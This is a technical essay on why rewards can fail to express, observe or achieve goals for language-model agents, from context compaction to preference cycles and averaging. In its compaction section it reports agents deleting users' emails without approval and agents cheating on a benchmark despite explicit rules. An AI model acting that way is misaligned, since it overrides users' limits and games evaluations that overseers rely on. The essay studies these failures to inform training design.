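For a single response to a single prompt, a suitable score can express any consistent ranking, because the scorer and the policy both read the entire text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many turns by issuing commands and reading the results. In that setting, the scorer, the agent, or both may see too little of what happened.

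Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing program and to undo every temporary change it makes. To test the repair, the agent has to pause either the nightly backups or the email alerts, and its last command must restart whichever service it paused. Training can fail to produce this behaviour for three different reasons:

- The goal is inexpressible if no reward of the kind in use ranks the agent's runs correctly, whatever numbers the developer picks.
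- It is unobservable if the correct score depends on facts that never reach the scorer.
- It is unachievable if the scores are correct but the policy lacks the information it needs to earn a high one.

### What the agent sees and when the reward comes

Most recent work treats these tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes. The environment has a true state, such as the settings on the company's server, and the model receives only observations, such as a command's output. *Agent Lightning* (2025), for instance, distinguishes the agent's full state from the part the model receives as input.

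Researchers differ on what that input contains. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an early method for training over many turns, uses the whole interaction history. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the policy acts on only the goal and the latest observation. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) assumes a bounded window of the history.

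The timing of rewards varies too. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) gives one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a reward to the last token of each turn, because the environment executes a command only once the command is complete.

If the policy and the scorer both receive the full transcript, including the environment's replies, a score for the complete transcript can still express any consistent ranking of transcripts, because transcripts still form a tree.

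### Scoring only the end

Suppose the scorer reads only the agent's closing message. A run in which the agent restarted the alerts and a run in which it forgot can both end with "Fixed, and everything is back to normal". Both runs then get the same score, so this kind of reward can't express the goal, even though the transcript contains enough to tell them apart.

A check of the server's final settings would catch the forgotten alerts. *PABU* (2026) likewise defines its reward on final states only. But the final settings are the same whether the agent paused the alerts and forgot them or an administrator paused them for maintenance, in which case the agent should leave them alone. To score both runs correctly, the developer has to give the scorer the command log or add to the state a record of who made each change.

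### Adding up scores for single steps

Suppose each command gets its own score, based on that command alone, and the agent's return is the sum of these scores. This can't express the goal, for the same reason it couldn't express consistent spelling. Restarting the backups would have to score higher than restarting the alerts in some runs and lower in others.

Adding up per-step scores is not a problem if each score can depend on the history. A developer can give −1 whenever the agent makes a temporary change and +1 whenever it undoes one of its own. The total is then the number of temporary changes still in place, multiplied by −1, which is what the company cares about. The agent also gets feedback long before the end.

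Without the −1, an agent could earn 10 points by pausing and restarting the alerts ten times. Discounting also distorts the total. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) maximises a discounted sum of step rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, making a change and undoing it a hundred steps later contributes −1 + 0.37 = −0.63, counted from the moment of the change, so the agent would lose points for a necessary test even if it cleaned up perfectly.

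### When a summary replaces the history

Long runs outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. The agent's software then usually prompts the model to summarise its work and continues from the summary, which developers call context compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with compaction, and its method is used in training the open model GLM-5.2. After compaction, its agent normally sees the system prompt, the summary and the last two exchanges, so it loses the user's original instruction unless the summary includes it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the instruction word for word and summarises only the work that followed.

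The scorer can still use the complete record, so the company's goal remains expressible. But suppose the summary mentions that the agent paused a service and omits which one. The policy then acts on the same text in both cases, so it restarts the backups with the same probability p in both. It is right with probability p if it had paused the backups and 1 − p if it had paused the alerts. If the two cases are equally common, its expected score is:

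½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

With the full history, the agent could score 1. If its summaries leave out the service's name, no change to the reward can raise its score above ½, so the goal is expressible but unachievable. The agent can avoid this limit if it can look up which service is off.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that such lookups explain why compaction seems harmless on standard tests. An agent can recover lost information by rereading its files, but not a rule that existed only in the lost context. They ran agents on a benchmark whose prompt contains three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Models differed widely. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, and those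 by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

They also examined 269 constraints that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build but 36% of the instructions about how to work, which include "undo your temporary changes". Compacting earlier and more often made little difference to task scores for two of the models, so a reward based on those scores would do little to train a model to keep the rules in its summaries. But the lost rules don't explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

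Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what agents do after losing an instruction. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any without approval. In 100 sessions, it never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some without approval afterwards in 30. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30. The researchers also prompted the agent to continue after compaction, which may account for part of the rise. In a cleaner comparison, they used the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the next message, and the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction explains much of the problem, though some agents disobeyed it even when it was in their context.

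In a larger set of tests, the summarisers kept only 17% of such instructions on average, and long chats with many user messages were the hardest. Extracting the instructions into a separate list and attaching it to the summary kept more than 90%.

Training can also improve the summaries. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, the agent's success rate on a set of software repairs ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They therefore train the model on its summaries and actions together, using the final task reward for both. *ReSum* (2025) similarly applies the final result to every segment between summaries.

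Jiang and colleagues object that the final reward is a noisy measure of any one summary's quality, because many later actions also affect the result. They add a second signal that measures how far the agent's behaviour after reading the summary departs from what the same model would do with the full history. With a small model, this raised success by 4.6 percentage points on a research benchmark and 4.3 on software repairs, compared with training on the task reward alone. But the signal treats the model's behaviour with the full history as correct, so if the model would have forgotten to restart the alerts even then, the signal doesn't correct the mistake.

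Even an ideal summariser can distinguish at most 2ᵇ histories with a summary of b bits. If the agent may have changed any combination of 100 settings, an exact record needs 100 bits. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit that allows for errors. The shortest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message that would let a second person answer the same questions without asking anything back. Computer scientists had already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

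One such question is whether an item belongs to a list, which an agent must answer to tell whether it made a particular change. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that only questions of this kind would follow. Answers based on its summary were little better than guesses, and much worse than those from a Bloom filter, a standard compact data structure, of the same size. An agent that keeps its list of changes in a file avoids the problem.

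### Showing the model the current state

Yuan and Xie (March 2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, replace the growing history with an explicit Markov state, which contains everything relevant to future decisions. They do this to make learning easier, whereas a summary discards part of the history to save space.

They used three puzzles in which the board is such a state: Sudoku, Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes) and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). They trained two small language models separately on each puzzle, with a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. One version of each model received the starting board and all moves so far, another received only the current board, and a third received every board and move so far. During testing, another model predicted each new board. The table gives the percentage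 of successful attempts on puzzles as hard as those in training.

| Model and puzzle | Starting board and moves | Current board only | All boards and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 97.1 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 75.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 89.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 79.8 | 67.4 |

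The starting board and the moves determine the current board, so every version had the information it needed, and all of them trained on the same reward. The models differed in how easily they learned, which Yuan and Xie's theory attributes to the number of cases that training must cover. Ten choices between two actions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, but these may lead to only a handful of distinct states. When the researchers hid the current board from the third version after training, its success rate fell to between 0% and 2%, so it had relied mostly on that board.

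The models had to output each move without reasoning first, because when allowed to reason, they tended to work out future boards. The gaps were therefore measured without the reasoning that models normally use to keep track of the board, and may be smaller in ordinary use.

A state that suits one goal can also lack information that another needs. The server's current settings may be all the agent needs to repair the billing program, but they don't show which changes the agent made. Yuan and Xie say that two histories may share a state only if the same future transitions and rewards follow from both, and that summarising alone doesn't guarantee this. If a developer gave both the policy and the scorer only the current settings, the limits on Markov rewards would return in full.

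### Facts that never reach the transcript

Some facts are missing even from a complete transcript. Suppose the restart command always prints "done", but the service fails to start in 10% of runs. A second command would reveal the failure and let the agent fix it. An agent that skips this check succeeds 90% of the time, and one that checks and repairs succeeds every time. A scorer that gives 1 whenever the transcript contains "done" rates both at 1. It cannot detect whether the company's goal was met, because successful and failed restarts can leave identical transcripts.

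The scorer can still rank the two policies correctly if it has the odds. It can give 0.9 for an unchecked "done" and 1 for a confirmed restart, so that the average score equals the true success rate. This works for expected scores in general, because the policy chooses its commands from the transcript alone. Given the transcript, the odds of each true state depend only on the environment, and the scorer can use the average reward over those states. In practice, a developer rarely knows these odds and would do better to let the scorer inspect the server.

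An inspection makes the reward accurate, but it doesn't help an agent that can't check for itself. Without the second command, the agent could succeed at most 90% of the time, even though the reward could still express perfect success as the goal.

### Being able to undo a change

The company might also want a stronger guarantee, that the agent never makes a change it can't undo. This guarantee is about what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate call such goals modal tasks. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning.

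They represent these tasks with a modal reward, R◇(s, a, τ), which depends on the state s, the action a and the environment's transition rule τ. The rule matters because it determines which states the agent can still reach. Their Theorem 3 shows that, for any one known transition rule, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way the modal reward does. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does so under every transition rule, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

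The proof is short. If the rule is known, the designer can insert it into the modal reward, leaving a reward that depends only on the state and action. The second part follows from the definition, since a modal reward is vacuous exactly when a single ordinary reward can match it under every rule. The substantive step is therefore to show that useful tasks are not vacuous.

For example, suppose two servers look identical to the agent, and deleting a log folder would speed up the repair on both. The first server has a snapshot that can restore the folder, but on the second the deletion would be permanent. The company wants the agent to delete the folder on the first server and keep it on the second. An ordinary reward gives each action the same number on both servers, so it ranks the actions wrongly on one of them.

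Plain text doesn't have this problem because its transition rule never changes. The first part of the theorem therefore covers every case, and a scorer can work out from the text itself what is still possible. For instance, it can enforce "always leave enough room to close every open bracket" by counting the open brackets and the tokens left before the length limit.

Developers often train agents in simulated environments, and a reward that lists the irreversible actions there may be wrong on a customer's server. Recording in the state whether a snapshot exists would make the goal expressible again, but someone would have to know that the snapshot matters. Skalse and Abate also point out that listing every state from which the agent can return would be laborious.

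They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns which actions are reversible. It estimates how well it could do at a separate task, returning to the start. The training program multiplies the main reward by a factor that is zero when return is impossible, so the agent gets no reward for a step it can't undo. They did not implement the method. The agent must keep exploring for its estimates to become accurate, and it would learn that a deletion is permanent by deleting something.

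## The conditions that remain once the reward can see everything

A score for the whole response can express any consistent ranking of responses, as long as the scorer sees everything that matters. But training compares policies, and for each prompt a policy defines a lottery over responses. Someone who ranks sonnets above haiku and haiku above limericks could prefer either a model that always writes a haiku or one that writes a sonnet half the time and a limerick otherwise. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences between lotteries an average score can represent.

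### Four axioms and a theorem

Let A, B and C be lotteries over responses, where a single certain response also counts as a lottery. A ≿ B means Alice finds A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means she finds them equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

| Axiom | Condition | Example | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both | Alice can compare any sonnet with any haiku, even if she only finds them equally good | Weighing values that have no common measure |
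| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | If a sonnet beats a haiku and a haiku beats a limerick, a sonnet beats a limerick | Following majority votes that form a cycle |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any p between 0 and 1 | If a sonnet beats a haiku, a coin flip between a sonnet and a limerick beats one between a haiku and a limerick | Capping the average rate of harmful responses |
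| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, some p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B | Some chance of a sonnet, with a limerick otherwise, is exactly as good as a certain haiku | Giving safety strict priority over helpfulness |

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Alice's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each response a number such that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher average u. The numbers are unique except that she can multiply them all by a positive constant and add any constant to them all.

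Alice can also use the axioms to find the numbers. She gives the sonnet 1 and the limerick 0. By continuity, some gamble between a sonnet and a limerick is exactly as good as a guaranteed haiku. If that gamble has a 60% chance of a sonnet, the haiku gets 0.6. Suppose a policy writes a sonnet on 20% of runs, a haiku on 50% and a limerick on 30%. Independence lets Alice replace each haiku with its equivalent gamble without changing how good the policy is. The chance of a sonnet is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is also the policy's average score. She can reduce every policy to a chance of a sonnet in this way, and a higher chance is better.

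Ranking the lotteries fixes the haiku's score at 0.6, whereas ranking only the responses would have allowed any value between 0 and 1.

### The extra axiom for Markov rewards

The theorem treats each response as a whole. To get a reward for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the step t added at the beginning of every history. The axiom requires, for every step t and all lotteries A and B:

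1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Here γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. If γ(t) is 1, Alice must be indifferent between a coin flip over t·A and B and a coin flip over t·B and A. She faces the extra step half the time in either case, and she must not care which history it delays. In terms of u, the axiom becomes:

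u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

Adding the same first step to two histories may shrink or close the gap between them, but can never reverse their order. Consistent spelling breaks this axiom, because the British "theatre" is better than the American "theater" after "colour" but worse after "color". Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of the XOR task to the same axiom.

Their Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for single steps such that:

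u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, and the empty history has value 0.

If the reward may depend on the history h, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after h as the change in value that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

For a three-token response, the rewards are u(y₀) − u(∅), then u(y₀y₁) − u(y₀), then u(y₀y₁y₂) − u(y₀y₁), where ∅ is the empty text. Their sum is u(y₀y₁y₂) − u(∅), because the intermediate values cancel. If Alice gives every unfinished text the value 0, this is the usual whole-response reward.

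Bowling and colleagues warn that a reward defined without temporal γ-indifference may require complete memory of the history. A scorer that reads the whole response has that memory, so it doesn't need this axiom. It still needs the other four, because without them there may be no utility function u from which to compute the reward.

### Responses that Alice cannot compare

Suppose a user asks for help writing to a dying relative. One draft is more honest and the other is kinder, and Alice doesn't think either is better. She may find them equally good, in which case she can give them equal scores, or she may find them incomparable.

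A small improvement shows whether Alice finds the two drafts equally good or can't compare them. Suppose she fixes a clumsy sentence in the honest draft. If the drafts were equally good before, she should now prefer the improved one to the kind one. If she still can't rank them, no scores fit her judgement, because the kind draft would need the same score as both versions of the honest draft, and the improved version must score higher than the original.

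A score can still respect every comparison that Alice does make, which is all that Abel and colleagues require. The economist Robert Aumann applied the same idea to lotteries in 1962 by dropping the completeness axiom, and Bowling and colleagues cite his theory.

But the score also ranks pairs that Alice left unranked. If a reward model gives the honest draft 0.71 and the kind one 0.70, training that maximises the average score favours honesty, although she never said that it should. Standard preference data doesn't show which pairs a rater would leave unranked, because raters must pick one of the two responses. If their choices split evenly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both responses the same score, whether the raters found them equally good or couldn't compare them.

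*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Developers could likewise ask raters to compare responses on honesty and kindness separately. That gives two scores, but the developer faces the same difficulty when combining them.

### When majority votes form a cycle

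Transitivity can fail even when every rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use a classic example, the Condorcet paradox. Applied to three poems written for the same prompt, it looks like this:

| Share of readers | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Sonnet | Haiku | Limerick |
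| One third | Haiku | Limerick | Sonnet |
| One third | Limerick | Sonnet | Haiku |

Suppose two thirds of readers prefer a sonnet to a haiku, two thirds prefer the haiku to a limerick, and two thirds prefer the limerick to the sonnet. No score can match this circular ranking, even if the scorer reads every word of each poem, because the sonnet would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to these votes, gives all three poems the same score and so predicts 50% for every comparison instead of the actual 67%.

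Small changes in the population can then have large effects. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a similar example. If the first group of readers grows to 34% and the other two are 33% each, the sonnet scores slightly higher than the other poems, and a policy that fully maximises the score writes only sonnets. If the second group has the extra percentage point instead, the policy writes only haikus.

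Liu and colleagues prove that, when no vote is tied, a score can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle, and that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses. In a simulation with three responses and randomly chosen shares for the six possible rankings, about 6% of populations produced a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided at least three raters rank at random. This holds even if some responses tend to rank higher, as long as their advantage stays within fixed bounds.

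That is less of a problem for training than it sounds. The theorem assumes bounded advantages, which is a poor fit for comparing a correct proof with gibberish, and a single cycle among thousands of bad responses is enough to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. A score can't match every vote there, but it can still rank the fourth response first.

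### How often cycles occur in model judgements

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and several teams have tested how consistent those models' judgements are. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare other models' responses to the same instructions. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. Part of the inconsistency arose because the judges favoured responses in one position in the prompt. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders of the responses, they found no cycles among 20 models.

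But averaging over instructions can hide a cycle on a particular prompt, and some inconsistency isn't random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to repeat comparisons on subjects including jokes and moral dilemmas. Suppose a model prefers A to B on 60% of runs and B to C on 70%. If its choices come from one set of scores plus independent random noise, it must prefer A to C on at least 70%. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

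Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent on its own, much as the three groups of readers do. A statistical model with multiple orderings often predicted the choices better than one with a single ordering. The number of orderings needed varied widely. Gemma 4 31B's choices required only one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

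### Comparing responses without a single score

The most direct remedy is to train a network that reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer, as Munos and colleagues do. This preference model can represent any cycle, but comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 predictions, whereas a reward model needs only ten scores.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that burden by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow in a plane. The preference for one response over another depends on the sine of the angle from its arrow to the other, measured anticlockwise. If the sonnet, haiku and limerick point 120° apart, each beats the next. The sine of 120° is 0.87, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives 0.69, which the logistic formula turns into the required 67%.

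Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles they built from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly. Bradley–Terry models were right 50% to 63% of the time, and no single score can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the gain with an 8-billion-parameter model was much smaller, from 90.6% to 91.9%.

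The arrows make it harder to represent a response that everyone prefers. To beat all three poems, a fourth arrow would need them all within the half-circle on its anticlockwise side, and arrows 120° apart never fit in a half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of them some cycle still leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score back in:

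preference for y₁ over y₂ = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + cyclic term

A high enough r lets one response beat every member of a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a harder test, the hybrid scored 70.95% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 70.10% for Bradley–Terry and 70.08% for the arrows alone. This small gain is little evidence about cycles, because most of the test involves picking the best of four responses, which a single score can also do.

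### Training a policy to win comparisons

A preference model has no score to maximise, so Munos and colleagues change the goal of training. They look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

P(π beats π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can gain by changing its policy. For the three poems, the equilibrium policy writes each a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes sonnets, it wins half of the comparisons when it writes a sonnet, a third when it writes a haiku and two thirds when it writes a limerick, for an average of half. A policy that always wrote one kind of poem would lose two thirds of the comparisons to some rival.

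The mixture also changes smoothly with the population. If the first group of readers grows to 34%, the equilibrium becomes 34% sonnets, 32% haikus and 34% limericks. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a single response only when one response beats every other by majority vote. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the aim as a policy that no rival dominates, instead of one that maximises a hidden utility.

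A policy can train against its own responses instead of a separate rival. In the method from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Every response still gets one number, but that number depends on what else the policy writes. A limerick gets a high reward while the policy writes mostly sonnets and a low one once it writes mostly haikus, so no fixed R(x, y) could replace this reward.

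These shifting rewards can make the policy itself move around the cycle. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues note that later methods aim for the stronger guarantee that the final policy approaches the equilibrium, so developers can deploy that policy directly.

The designer also has to choose the payoff the players compete for. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the probability of winning is one option, and that using its log-odds instead links the game to ordinary reward training.

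Results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter language model won more comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark when trained with their preference model than with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. But its responses were longer, and in most of these runs it did worse once the benchmark corrected for length. Huang and colleagues report a win rate of 46.8% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. That comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of representing cycles.

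Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that preparing for the strongest rival may be too pessimistic. Their alternative starts from one response and repeatedly moves to another, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. They also show that the choice of method matters little when differences between scores explain the preferences almost completely. In that case, the first round of both their method and a natural version of Nash training is nearly the same as ordinary reward training. The second round adds the main correction for what the scores leave out, and later rounds add almost nothing.

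### Are the axioms demands of rationality?

Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. A standard argument for this is the money pump. Suppose an editing program always replaces a poem with one that the majority prefers, and pays for computing time at each change. If it replaces the sonnet with the limerick, the limerick with the haiku and the haiku with the sonnet, it has paid three times and is back to the poem it started with.

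Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they behave when pursuing them. This reply defends the theory but is less useful to developers, because reward models learn from the choices raters actually make.

The money pump argument is also less convincing when the preferences come from a group. None of the readers has cyclical preferences, and the cycle appears only when a developer treats their majority votes as one person's preferences. The developer could instead adopt a coherent goal, such as the highest average satisfaction, but that requires knowing how strongly each reader prefers one poem to another, which the votes don't record.

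The argument for completeness is weaker still. An editor who can't compare an honest draft with a kind one might swap an improved version of the honest draft for the kind one, then swap the kind one for the original honest draft, and end up with a worse draft than they started with. The editor can avoid this by remembering what they gave up, without ranking honesty against kindness.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues (David Abel is an author of both papers), but argues that a goal can break the axioms and still be reasonable. Someone may value both happiness and justice without a rate of exchange between them, or may care about risk in a way that breaks the independence axiom. The paper advises designers to check what a goal loses when they write it as a reward, and to consider other ways of stating the goal when the loss matters, but it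 doesn't recommend giving up rewards.

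## What taking the average of the scores rules out

The independence axiom lets an average represent Alice's preferences between policies, and many ordinary goals break it. The formula for the expected score shows why. For a fixed reward, it is:

J(π) = Σ P(x) × π(y | x) × R(x, y)

The sum runs over all prompts and responses, and P(x) is the probability of prompt x. Training can change only the response probabilities π(y | x), and the formula multiplies each of them by a constant, so J is linear in them. Suppose a policy moves one percentage point of probability from a response that scores 0.2 to one that scores 0.7. Its expected score on that prompt rises by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is the same whether the policy already gave the better response 2% or 90% of the time, and it doesn't depend on what the policy does on other prompts.

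The expected score of a mixture of two policies is therefore a weighted average of their expected scores. If a developer flips a coin before each response to decide which of two models writes it, the expected score is halfway between the two models' expected scores.

### A ranking of responses leaves the scale open

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which Alice ranks as bad, fair and good. One policy always gives the fair response, and another gives the bad or the good response with equal probability.

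| Scores for bad, fair and good | Always fair | Even mix of bad and good |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 0, 9, 10 | 9 | 5 |

All three sets of scores match Alice's ranking of the responses, but they rank the policies differently. The order depends on how far the fair response's score is from the bad score, as a fraction of the distance from the bad score to the good one. The steady policy ranks higher if that fraction is larger than the other policy's chance of a good response.

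Some comparisons depend only on the ranking. A policy that is good on 50% of runs and bad on 20% beats one that is good on 40% and bad on 30%, whatever the scale. But when one policy has both more good responses and more bad ones, which policy is better depends on the scale.

The same problem arises between prompts. If a model could give its best response to every prompt, ranking the responses to each prompt would be enough. In practice, training that improves some responses makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization. The average loss fell, but the loss for 27% of the prompts ended up higher than at the start.

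They also prove that no training algorithm can always find the best achievable model if its only data are judgements of which response is better. Two developers might agree on every judgement, and so give the algorithm the same data, but still want different models because one cares more about the medical prompts and the other about the poems.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how much this can cost. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, and further training as a way of choosing which strategy to use for which prompt. In one of their examples, the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. With illustrative numbers, the true value of each strategy might be:

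| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use an unusual method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Checking every step is the best strategy overall, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. Earlier research showed that standard training on human preferences behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for first place and one for second. Direct answers get four points, checking gets three and the unusual method gets two, so training selects direct answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is how preference training can suppress useful reasoning habits, such as backtracking.

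The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns from rankings. For each combination, there is some goal on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free rankings. The result is a worst case and doesn't establish how often real goals come close to it.

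### Where reward models get their scale

A Bradley–Terry reward model does infer a scale from how often raters choose each response. If a fraction p of raters prefer one response to another, the gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 60% of raters prefer the fair response to the bad one, and 90% prefer the good response to the fair one. The gaps are 0.4 and 2.2, so if the bad response is set to 0, the fair one scores 0.4 and the good one 2.6. A policy that gives the bad and good responses equally often then averages 1.3, compared with 0.4 for one that always gives the fair response, although nobody asked the raters about such a mix.

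*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains what the formula assumes about the raters. Each rater is drawn at random from a population, adds a personal bias to the score of each response, and picks the response with the higher total. The formula follows if the biases are independent and come from Gumbel distributions (a standard family of bell-like curves) with the same spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model of noisy scores by setting the scale of the noise to 1, so one point of reward is one unit of noise in the raters' choices.

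If every comparison became twice as noisy, all the gaps would halve and the ranking of policies would stay the same. A problem arises because raters may agree strongly about something trivial. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. If 99% of raters prefer the corrected version in each case, both corrections are worth 4.6 points. If the prompts are equally common, a model that fixes two spelling mistakes gets a higher expected score than one that fixes only the medical advice.

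The choice frequencies are also hard to observe, because most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses. The reward model has to estimate them from similar cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the labels reflect the raters' fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreements about values.

Adding a constant to every score on one prompt raises every policy's expected score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predictions or the ranking of policies. But multiplying the differences between scores on one prompt by 10 gives that prompt ten times as much influence over which policy wins.

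Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements about hypothetical payments, each taking roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A reward fitted to perfect data of this kind would identify the best achievable model if, as the researchers assume, utility rises in proportion to money, so that an improvement worth $5 matters five times as much as one worth $1. On held-out examples, a model trained on the payments predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The first model was trained to predict payments, so an advantage is unsurprising, but the result does show that the payments weren't just noise.

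### Why no score can ask for a fair coin

Even a perfect scale can't express some goals. Suppose the prompt is "Flip a coin", and Alice wants "heads" and "tails" with equal probability. No choice of scores makes that the only best policy. If one answer scores higher, the best policy always gives that answer. If the scores are equal, every mixture of the two has the same expected score, so the even split only ties with the others, including always saying "heads".

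An average can't exceed the highest score it includes, and it equals that score only if every response in the average has it. For each prompt, the optimal policies are therefore all the probability distributions over the top-scoring responses. When a single response has the top score, the only optimal policy gives that response every time.

Training on tied scores doesn't correct a biased coin either. When training subtracts the group's mean score, four coin flips with equal scores all get zero, so the scores don't change the policy. If it output "heads" on 90% of runs before the update, it still does afterwards. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make a mixture uniquely best, but only because the penalty depends on the policy's probabilities.

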